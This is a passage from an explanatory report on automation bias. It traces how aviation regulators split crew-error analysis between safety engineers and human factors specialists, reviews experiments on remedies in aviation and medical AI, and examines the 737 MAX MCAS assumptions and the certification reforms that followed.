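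The US pilots' union wanted the rule to go further. It asked the FAA to favour designs that keep pilots actively involved in controlling the aircraft, because a crew that only monitors is slower to detect failures. Bainbridge had described a similar problem 30 years earlier. The FAA declined to require active involvement for every system because that might add too much workload, but it agreed that a design should enable crews to understand the situation and detect failures in time to act.

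### How a manufacturer shows compliance

Under the EASA guidance, a manufacturer first identifies the features that deserve the closest examination, which are those that are new, complex or closely connected with other systems. The manufacturer then lists the requirements that apply to each feature and agrees with the regulator on how to test it. This is a reasonable way to find confusing designs, but it works less well for automation bias. A simple aid that has worked reliably for years will usually get a lighter examination, even though its good record encourages pilots to stop checking it.

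Regulators from Brazil, Canada, Europe and the United States found that they were applying the rule differently. They agreed on further guidance through CATA, their joint group for large aircraft, in *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018). Under this guidance, several crews who represent the airline pilots who will use the aircraft fly realistic scenarios in a simulator, test rig or aircraft. The test designers may introduce a failure, bad weather or a request from air traffic control, and must not tell the crews the details in advance. A trained observer records errors, hesitation and unexpected strategies, then interviews the crew. A questionnaire is not enough by itself, because pilots do not notice all their own mistakes. Mosier's pilots, for example, remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

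One crew is too few, and regulators set the minimum at between three and five. Groups this small can reveal common errors but are likely to miss rare ones. The table gives the chance that no crew makes a particular error, assuming each crew faces the situation once and the crews are independent.

| Share of all crews who would make the error | Chance that none of 3 crews makes it | Chance that none of 5 crews makes it |
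| --- | --- | --- |
| 41% (the miss rate of Skitka's aided students) | 21% | 7% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% |
| 1% | 97% | 95% |

A design that misled one crew in ten would therefore have a better than even chance of passing a five-crew test without anyone making the error. The conditions in which over-reliance develops would also be hard to reproduce in a test. Pilots in a test session have good reason to expect something to go wrong, whereas the Royal Majesty's officers had used a dependable GPS for more than three years.

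Observers in these tests may still learn why a crew overlooked a discrepancy, which a traditional safety assessment does not show. The manufacturer can then change the design and test it again. But five crews are too few to estimate a miss rate for a fault tree. The rule therefore created a second way of examining crew error alongside the safety assessment, with different methods and largely different experts.

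The manufacturer must show compliance with both rules. Human factors specialists do much of the work for 25.1302, and the FAA describes the topics in its accompanying guidance as "human factors considerations". The business aircraft maker Cessna told the FAA that it would need to hire such specialists and might have to wait for the few that the agency employed. The FAA replied that it was still defining its own specialists' roles. Five years later, CATA reported that some manufacturers were still looking only at workload and that a few lacked the knowledge to collect valid evidence about human performance.

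### The nuclear regulator's different arrangement

The US nuclear industry went through a similar change after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out to show that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed. High temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve suggested a leak, but the operators explained them away, and part of the reactor's core melted. This comes close to what Mosier and Skitka later called an omission error.

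In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a Division of Human Factors Safety, whose work included control rooms, procedures and operator qualifications. The commission also required plants to review their control rooms for features that could mislead operators. Aviation had nothing as formal at the time. The FAA's 1996 team was still asking the agency to put human factors specialists on its certification teams.

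The nuclear industry kept human error in its risk calculations when it gave human factors its own organisation. In 1982 the National Research Council committee said the industry was ordering safety analyses that included human errors and used fault trees among other methods. A year later the nuclear regulator published Swain and Guttmann's handbook of human error probabilities. So human factors specialists could improve a control room while risk analysts estimated how often its operators would still fail.

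The FAA's advice to give crews full credit came before the separate human factors rule, 25.1302, so the rule cannot have caused it. Regulators could have adopted the rule and also asked for rough estimates of crew error in the safety assessment. The nuclear regulator asked for similar estimates, although its tables do not cover over-reliance itself.

### Why human factors specialists took it on

The most obvious explanation is that psychologists had the right expertise. Finding out why a pilot overlooks a gauge involves watching pilots, varying the equipment and measuring what they do. Psychologists know how to do this, but few of the people who designed and certified aircraft did. The 1996 FAA team visited four aircraft manufacturers and an avionics company, and none of them had given its designers a comprehensive written set of principles for designing around the crew. FAA test pilots often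 had to judge a cockpit subjectively. However, in some companies a "human factors specialist" was someone with experience of flying and flight testing rather than training in psychology.

Expertise explains well why human factors specialists did the research, but it explains less well why the results were kept out of the safety assessment, since engineers routinely use findings from other fields. The 1982 committee, which included both engineers and human factors specialists, wanted a single analysis.

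Funding from the Act made the human factors programmes larger but cannot have started them, because NASA's programme dated from 1973 and Wiener and Curry published in 1980, eight years before the Act passed. The money probably did more to shape later work. Congress set aside a sum solely for human factors research, and an agency with such a budget will tend to treat over-reliance as a human factors problem. The support was not secure, however, and the 1996 team complained that economic pressure was reducing investment in human expertise.

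The habit of attributing accidents to human error also played a part. GAO's *Human Factors* (1996) quotes an FAA estimate that human error was a factor in about 80% of fatal aircraft accidents. Readers of that figure may conclude that most of the remaining danger comes from people, and that experts on people should deal with it. Congress seems to have reasoned this way in 1988 when it asked for "corrective measures for human errors".

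The label helped human factors specialists argue for more research, but it also drew attention away from the designs that led people into error. The 1982 committee thought that investigators often misused human error as an explanation for accidents, and wanted NASA to study what led to the errors. The 1996 team likewise wanted investigators to look past "pilot error" to design, training and procedures. Both argued for a broader account of accidents, in which the equipment's designers would share responsibility.

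The best explanation for why over-reliance stayed out of the safety assessment is the lack of usable numbers, which was the FAA's own reason for leaving out crew error. The 1996 team described a more general problem, a "natural tendency" to assume that whatever people can easily quantify matters more. It was writing about the costs and benefits of safety improvements, but the remark applies equally to fault trees.

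But the lack of numbers does not explain why human factors specialists took the problem on, because software errors also lacked usable numbers and stayed with engineers. Engineers already knew how to examine software but mostly did not know how to examine a pilot's attention. Missing numbers and missing expertise together explain the transfer better than either does alone. The money and the human error label reinforced an existing division.

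### Whether safety engineers handed it over

Contrary to the common account, pilots and accident investigators described the danger of automation bias before it appeared in any safety assessment. Human factors researchers also tell the history this way. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens traces research on people and automation to aviation accidents, beginning with the Eastern Air Lines crash in the Everglades.

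Some safety engineers also recognized the problem. One sat on the 1982 committee that asked for a joint hazard analysis of crew and machine. Nancy Leveson, who later co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, devoted a chapter of her system safety textbook *Safeware* (1995) to the role of people in automated systems. She warned that monitoring jobs with little to do can make people complacent and too reliant on the automation. Her book appeared a year before Mosier and Skitka's paper on automation bias.

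"Handed over" also implies that safety engineers once dealt with the problem. Some did think about it, but under the FAA's guidance for safety assessments, they never had to estimate how often crews would fail to check an aid. An assessment that assumes the crew will always check leaves out over-reliance, so it contains no analysis of the problem to hand over.

The closest thing to a deliberate transfer is the 1996 team's request that the 25.1309 group leave changes on crew error to others. The team was asking for the subject, and safety engineers were not trying to get rid of it, contrary to the common account. The proposed new group was still to include engineers. The Act of 1988 assigned research to the FAA without taking any task away from safety engineers, and rule 25.1302 added a requirement without removing the safety assessment.

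The division of work was therefore incomplete. Human factors specialists named the problem, did most of the research and now run most of the tests under 25.1302, but safety engineers kept the calculation of how reliable the equipment must be. In September 2013, four months after the FAA adopted the rule, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint group of government and industry, sent the agency 29 more findings and 18 recommendations on how crews use modern flight decks.

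## Which remedies reduce automation bias, and who controls them

Human factors specialists took on both the research and the job of finding remedies, which they have tested since the late 1990s, at first on students and pilots in simulators and more recently on doctors. Two common safeguards, adding a second person and telling people to double-check, made no measurable difference in the main early experiment that tested them. Other remedies reduced errors but did not eliminate them.

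### A second crew member

An airliner has two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested this arrangement with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. They flew the same kind of simulated flight as in her first experiment, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. One student in each pair did the flying and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments but also had to solve 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

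The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Across both crew sizes, crews missed an average of 1.85 of six events (31%) and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong directives (54%). If two students watched independently and each missed 31% of the events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, and pairs would miss about 0.6 events on average. With 48 crews of each size, a gap that large would have been more than three times the standard error, so Skitka would very probably have detected it.

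In Skitka's experiment, published in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*, the paired students' misses were evidently not independent. Both students relied on the same aid, so when it gave no alert, neither had a reason to look. Each may also have left the watching to the other, and the co-pilot's arithmetic probably made misses more likely.

Professional pilots, unlike the students, train to work as a crew. In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a companion simulation study with airline pilots, and automation bias persisted there too. But every pilot flew in a pair, and without solo pilots for comparison, nobody can tell from the study how much the second pilot helped.

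### Training and prompts to verify

Skitka used the same 96 crews to compare three kinds of instruction. She told some crews that they could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and told others that they had to. The remaining crews also had to verify the directives, after she taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
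| --- | --- |
| Crews could verify | 3.84 (64%) |
| Crews must verify | 3.31 (55%) |
| Crews must verify, and learned about the errors | 2.59 (43%) |

Crews who learned about the errors followed about a third fewer wrong directives than crews with the ordinary instruction. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a good result for a briefing. The order to verify had no significant effect by itself, and neither did showing half of the crews the word "Verify" on screen with every directive. Because the prompt appeared with right and wrong directives alike, it gave no clue about which ones to check.

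None of this reduced omission errors, which is a serious gap, and there is probably a reason for it. A directive gives a person a prompt to check the gauge. When the aid is silent, the person can catch a problem only by continuing to scan the instruments, which is the work the aid was supposed to save.

Later research supports telling people that a system makes mistakes. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants choose job applicants using an AI dashboard. Participants who were told about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly. They also thought more highly of their own decisions, although that is weak evidence that the decisions were better. Stronger evidence is that participants who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. Kupfer and colleagues also describe process-control experiments in which trainees experienced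 a system's errors during practice and relied on it less afterwards.

Practice can also teach people to trust automation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

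| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A useful follow-up would put a wrong suggestion among the first ten for some readers, to test whether seeing an early error protects them later.

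Formal training in AI also has limits. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

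| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The averages cover all six cases, including three where both groups received the same sound advice. If the whole loss in reasoning score came from the three altered cases, the loss was about 28 points on each.

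The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that the course was useless; untrained physicians might have done worse. Like the mammogram experiment, it also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, summarises a simulated diagnostic study that gives better evidence that bad advice is worse than none. Incorrect AI recommendations made the study's 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

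### Holding people accountable

Experiments on accountability have given conflicting results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation bias errors in a flight simulation when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots, it made no significant difference. Contrary to their expectation, Kupfer and colleagues found that participants who were reminded that they were responsible for choosing an applicant did not check more than the others.

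Perhaps airline pilots already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter can add little, while students taking part for course credit start with almost no sense of responsibility. This would explain the first two results but not Kupfer's, since her participants weren't responsible for passengers either. A reminder of responsibility may be too weak. People learn from it that a mistake would be theirs, but not that the system makes mistakes or where to look for them, and in Kupfer's experiment it was the information about errors that increased checking.

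Managers should not assume that a person will check an AI system's decisions just because they have made that person formally responsible for them. Accountability establishes who must answer for a mistake, which may be reason enough to have it, but there is little evidence that it prevents mistakes.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the aid's. They can then compare the two, and anyone reviewing the decision can see how much the aid changed their judgement.

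Some of the older medical evidence comes from studies with this structure. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of automation bias recommended counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician starts with the right answer and gives it up for the computer's wrong one. Counting these requires knowing what the clinician thought beforehand. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties, from research going back to at least 1999. So reaching the right answer unaided does not always stop a clinician from abandoning it.

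The 7% rate among Rosbach's own 28 pathology experts is near the low end of that range. The experts made estimates alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI, working under time pressure on half of the 20 images in each round. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did abandon one, their new answer was further from the truth.

Researchers measure this kind of influence as the "weight of advice":

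weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving halfway is usually sensible if the advice is honest and independent of their own estimate. In an earlier study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI, the average weight was 0.54. On a related measure, Rosbach's experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much influence as their own first one, and more when they were short of time.

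By that standard, the experts' overall reliance was about right, and the AI improved their performance on the whole. But they also gave weight to the AI's estimate when it was wrong. They needed a way to tell good advice from bad, because a remedy that made them discount all advice equally would prevent some errors but also lose much of the AI's help.

It is hard to say whether deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduces automation bias. The experts made their two sets of estimates two weeks apart, so they are unlikely to have remembered the first set, and they all did the two rounds in the same order. If a hospital asked doctors for an answer just before showing them the AI's, they might resist bad advice more, but they might also defend their own mistakes against good advice. The hospital would at least have a record of how often its doctors changed their minds and whether they were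 right to, which it could not get from a system that shows the advice immediately.

### Confidence signals and explanations

An aid can show how likely it is to be wrong in a given case, so that people check its advice when checking is most useful. Goddard and colleagues listed updated confidence levels among the design features that could reduce automation bias, along with the position of advice on the screen and providing information instead of a recommendation.

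Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a signal of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Each physician assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

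Physicians who saw both signals, a traffic light and a benchmark figure, scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because it comes from a randomised trial with practising professionals and reviewers who did not know which group they were scoring. However, the true benefit could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. Because the trial combined the two signals, it also does not show whether the benchmark figure added anything to the traffic light.

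A further difficulty with using language models to check a language model is that they may share its mistakes, which is the kind of common cause failure that engineers look for in fault trees. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the three checking models had no particular reason to share them. Errors that a model makes on its own may be harder to catch. Suppose a model gives wrong advice in 10 of every 100 cases. If the checkers miss one error in ten, one patient in 100 gets wrong advice with a green light. If the checkers share half of the model's mistakes, at least five patients do. A doctor who has learned to relax at a green light might then check those five cases less than before.

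Explanations have a less consistent record. In principle, a doctor can read an aid's reasons and find the flaw in them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 study of radiologists, was motivated by this hope. It varied the format of GPT-4's advice and left the model's mistakes in. According to a trade report, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists did best with a detailed step-by-step rationale, and less well with a bare diagnosis or a list of five possibilities with short justifications. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

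These findings can both be true, because overall accuracy and automation bias can rise together. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a fluent explanation leads doctors to accept the aid's advice in five more of the right cases and three more of the wrong ones. The doctors make two more correct diagnoses overall but follow bad advice more often. A study can show that explanations reduce automation bias only if it reports the cases with wrong advice separately.

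### The effort of checking

Human factors researchers have traditionally blamed workload when people stop checking automation, but the evidence from medicine is mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues interrupted some of their medical students and gave some of the students harder prescriptions, but neither change affected automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

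Lyell and Coiera's review of the same year offered another explanation, that a person's reliance on an aid depends on how hard its output is to verify. Checking a warning light against a gauge takes a glance, but checking an AI's reading of a scan may mean reading the whole scan again, in which case the AI has saved no time. That much checking can be too much even for someone with a single task and no interruptions.

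As aids improve, people must spend more time checking to find each error. The table shows the average time this takes, assuming that a check always reveals an error when there is one.

| How often the aid is wrong | Each check takes 10 seconds | Each check takes 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 time in 20 | About 3 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 time in 1,000 | About 2 hours 50 minutes | About 83 hours |

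A hospital would give its doctors 83 hours to find one mistake only if the mistake were very serious. Doctors' schedules leave no time to verify everything, so it is not surprising if they don't do it when told to. Lyell and colleagues considered verification the key to avoiding errors but acknowledged that attempts to encourage it had had limited success.

Easy checks are not enough, however. Skitka's students had an accurate gauge on the same screen as the aid, and on average they still followed more than half of the wrong directives. Checking took almost no effort, but they had little reason to do it at any particular moment. The information about errors gave them a general reason to check, while a case-by-case signal like Qazi's gives a reason to check in a specific case. A designer probably needs to provide both an easy check and a reason to use it.

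Display design directly affects how hard it is to check a system's output. Kupfer and colleagues recommend less aggregated data because a dashboard that condenses each applicant into a single score leaves little to inspect. Mosier had made the same complaint about cockpits. But a designer can display only the readings that the system collects. If an AI produces a diagnosis without any intermediate findings that a doctor could confirm, rearranging the screen will not supply them.

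### Who can apply each remedy

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a patient-safety guide for hospitals, recommends both making the technology more reliable and helping clinicians judge how reliable it is. Most of the experiments above concern clinicians' and pilots' judgement, while whoever builds the system controls its reliability. The remedies divide roughly as follows.

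| Who controls it | Remedy | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators and trainers | Add a second person | No measurable benefit among students |
| Operators and trainers | Teach people about the errors | A third fewer commission errors, no change in omission errors |
| Operators and trainers | Make people accountable | Conflicting results |
| Operators and interface designers | Ask for a judgement before showing advice | Reveals reliance, but its benefit is unproven |
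| Interface designers | Add a fixed prompt to verify | No measurable benefit |
| Interface designers and engineers | Show confidence case by case | 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning |
| Interface designers and engineers | Explain the advice | Can raise accuracy, but also trust in wrong advice |
| Engineers | Reduce failures and make the remaining ones detectable | Follows from the failure arithmetic, not from experiments on people |

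In a bowtie analysis, a method from safety engineering, the analyst puts an unwanted event in the centre of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and marks the barriers that could interrupt each path. Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, in *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, applied the method to automation bias in AI systems that support clinical decisions and proposed preventive measures. It suits a problem that several people are responsible for, because a manager can assign each barrier to one of them.

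The largest potential gains in the table are in the engineers' row. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid failed to announce 6 of every 100 events, and students using it missed about 2.4 of those 6. If engineers cut the silent failures from 6 to 2, students would miss at most 2, even if they stopped checking altogether. People do check less when an aid is more reliable, but in this example the reduction in silent failures outweighs the effect of less checking.

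An independent warning can do even more. In each section of a fault tree, engineers look for ways to reduce risk by factors of hundreds or thousands, and a warning that fails once in 10,000 times can achieve this if the crew respond to it. Teaching Skitka's crews about automation bias reduced their commission errors by a factor of about 1.5. The teaching is still useful because it is cheap and an airline can introduce it without waiting for a new aircraft, but it could not make a design safe if that design depends on crews noticing a silent failure nearly every time. Skitka's results suggest that the Department of Defense is right to rank training low among safety measures.

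Engineers cannot always supply an independent warning. A second instrument can measure altitude, but a diagnosis may only be checkable by another model or another doctor. Remedies that work through people therefore matter more for AI advice than they do in a cockpit, but they have weaker effects than the other remedies.

Human factors specialists have only partial authority over the remedies with the best support. They can write the training on automation bias, but an airline or hospital has to make time for it. They can also design a traffic light that doctors notice and understand, but somebody else has to build a signal that turns red when the advice is wrong and doesn't fail together with the aid. On the Royal Majesty, better training might have led the officers to check the Loran-C, but only a change to the system could have made the position alarm sound.

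## How crew behaviour returned to the safety assessment after the 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the aircraft's nose down, and both crews noticed and fought it. These were not cases of automation bias, since neither crew missed a problem because an aid gave no warning, and neither followed bad advice. The same sensor also set off a false stall warning. Obeying it would have meant lowering the nose, but the pilots kept trying to raise it.

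Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that crews would respond correctly to a failure. FAA guidance allowed safety engineers to make this assumption and leave the study of crew error to human factors specialists. The assumption proved wrong on three flights, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that the engines tended to pitch the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. A bad reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors could set it off. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches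 on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

In the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), US investigators examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS operating when it should not. They published it before Indonesia and Ethiopia had finished investigating the crashes, and they were concerned with certification rather than probable cause. Boeing told them that it had assumed, among other things, that:

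- pilots readily recognise an unwanted input and can override it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure
- doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength
- pilots act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, for example by re-trimming
- pilots carry out the emergency steps they have memorised in training.

These assumptions, which Boeing used for flight controls on all its models, were consistent with the FAA's rules and flight test guide. In the guide, the FAA assumed that a pilot "will take immediate action" to reduce such forces, so the forces would be brief.

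On this basis, Boeing graded unwanted MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing's scale had two worse grades, "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

The grade affected the design. If Boeing had graded unwanted MCAS operation as catastrophic, it would have struggled to justify a system that one sensor could activate, because the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) did not normally allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe. An assumption about pilots therefore helped determine how much protection the equipment needed.

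### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS could, and the pilots responded. In 2016 Boeing extended what MCAS did at low speed, had pilots evaluate it again in a motion simulator, and kept the grade.

The tests covered how pilots responded to a moving stabiliser, whatever had made it move. This had some logic, since one test could then represent many different faults. But the testers did not simulate a bad angle-of-attack reading, so they also left out its other effects in the cockpit.

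| What the pilots noticed | Simulator tests | Accident flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nose going down and heavier control forces | Yes | Yes |
| The control column shaking to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| An alert that the airspeed readings disagreed | No | Yes |
| An alert that the altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |

Pilots in the simulator faced one problem, indicated by the turning trim wheel, whereas pilots on the accident flights faced several apparent problems at once because several systems used the same sensor. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses.

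Boeing also reasoned that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for that, which includes disconnecting the electric trim with two cutout switches and then trimming by hand. But on the accident flights the trim came in bursts of up to about ten seconds and stopped when the pilots used their trim switches, so each time they seemed to have corrected it.

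### What the crews faced

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right one. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew then extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS operated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully in the last few cycles, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

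These pilots did much of what Boeing had assumed they would. They noticed the input and re-trimmed promptly and repeatedly, but they did not identify it as a runaway stabiliser or use the cutout switches, which would have stopped the input.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. Their captain used the cutout switches, turned them back to normal, and cut the trim out again when the problem returned almost at once. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Even this crew did not respond as quickly as Boeing had assumed. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer.

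Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the effects of a bad sensor and told pilots to leave the switches in cutout. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 rose to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the recorded data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the switches were no longer in cutout. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

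None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. If only one crew in 100 departed from Boeing's assumptions, the chance of three in a row doing so would be one in a million. This figure overstates the evidence against those assumptions, because investigators concentrate on flights that crash and may not hear about crews who handled the same fault easily. But for two crashes to represent a failure rate of one in 100, about 200 crews would have had to face the fault, and the NTSB described only one that landed safely.

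### Earlier warnings and the 2019 recommendations

Human factors specialists already knew that secondary warnings could make it hard for a crew to identify the main failure. The FAA's 1996 team on flight deck automation had described the problem. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory". It also called for better ways to check the assumptions about crews in safety assessments.

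The NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) examined four accidents that killed 715 people, including the crash of American Airlines Flight 587, which lost its vertical stabiliser over New York in November 2001. On that aircraft, a pedal movement that had a modest effect at low speed could move the rudder fully at high speed, and the first officer may not have realised that he was causing the motion he was trying to correct. The NTSB found that safety assessments did not analyse failures of this kind, in which the equipment works as designed but the pilot misunderstands it. The most rigorous tests of how people and aircraft interact took place after engineers had finished most of the safety assessment and settled the design.

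The Board contrasted this with nuclear power, where analysts estimated operator error, and with the military. The Department of Defense included human error analysis in its system safety standard, which the FAA itself cited in guidance for another of its safety programmes. Twelve years before the Lion Air crash, the Board asked the FAA to amend its advice on rule 25.1309 to cover failures in the interaction between people and aircraft.

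In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first was to require Boeing to consider every alert that could accompany a failure wherever its 737 MAX safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed. The second was to require the same for all other large US aircraft, and the third was to alert foreign regulators. The fourth and fifth were to develop ways to test assumptions about pilots, with help from industry and human factors experts, and then to build these methods into FAA rules and guidance. The last two were to develop standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and to require that these systems be installed.

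The request for better methods is the most relevant to automation bias. Adding the missing alerts to a simulator test would have exposed the weakness in the MCAS assessment, but it would not help with an aid that goes wrong without setting off alerts. Assessing such an aid requires evidence that crews will notice an error when nothing prompts them to look for it.

### What Congress and the FAA changed

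Airlines could not fly the 737 MAX for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required major changes in how the FAA certifies large aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Under section 108, the FAA must form a team to review each application for a large aircraft's type certificate, the approval of its design. The team must include experts in human factors as well as aerodynamics, flight controls, software and systems design. The 1996 team had already asked for human factors specialists on certification teams.

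Section 115 dealt with the safety assessment. According to the FAA, Congress told the agency to emphasise that applicants must clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them. The FAA did so in its 2024 circular, AC 25.1309-1B. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposed rule that preceded the circular, defines error broadly enough to cover both omission and commission errors.

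The main change for crews is in paragraph 5.3.5 of the circular. If a design meets the rule only if the crew recognises a failure and acts, the maker should now verify that the aircraft provides the indications, that crews "will, in fact" recognise them, and that crews can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. The table compares this with the 1988 advice.

| | 1988 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
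| When a maker can count on the crew | When the task is reasonable and the maker can realistically expect crews to do it correctly | When the maker has also verified recognition and response |
| Evidence | Mainly engineering and operational judgement | Judgement, service experience and human factors evaluations |
| Advice on the crew's response | No human factors specialists named in the advice on crew action | Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists, "as appropriate" |
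| If crews may not respond in time | The maker cannot take credit for their response | The maker should work out which tasks or systems to change |
| Numerical estimates of crew error | "Not considered feasible" | "Not currently considered feasible" |

Verifying how crews respond is a real advance on assuming they will respond correctly. A maker who followed this advice for MCAS would have had to show that airline crews recognise a runaway stabiliser when the column is shaking and the airspeed readings disagree. The FAA also added "failure of sensors that provide data to multiple systems" to its examples of common causes, which describes the 737 MAX's fault well. But it was less explicit than the NTSB about competing alerts. It says the number of failure conditions may affect how crews perform, and leaves the maker to decide what to test.

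The FAA also warns manufacturers about "overreliance on flightcrew and maintenance actions". It uses "overreliance" here for engineers who trust crews too much, whereas accident reports had used the word for crews' excessive trust in their equipment.

The new advice still gives full credit for a successful check. If crews can recognise the indications and the workload is not excessive, the maker may treat the response as "satisfactorily accomplished". Suppose five crews fly a test in which an aid goes wrong, and all five notice. The maker can then leave missed failures out of the fault tree, even though the result is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

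Elsewhere in the circular, the FAA advises manufacturers to build extra caution into the analysis or design when they cannot validate an assumption that is critical to the result. For crews, this could mean assuming a deliberately high miss rate, or designing the aircraft so that safety does not depend on the crew noticing a problem. The FAA does not apply the advice to crew error in this way, and it kept the 1988 allowance for crews to discover "obvious failures".

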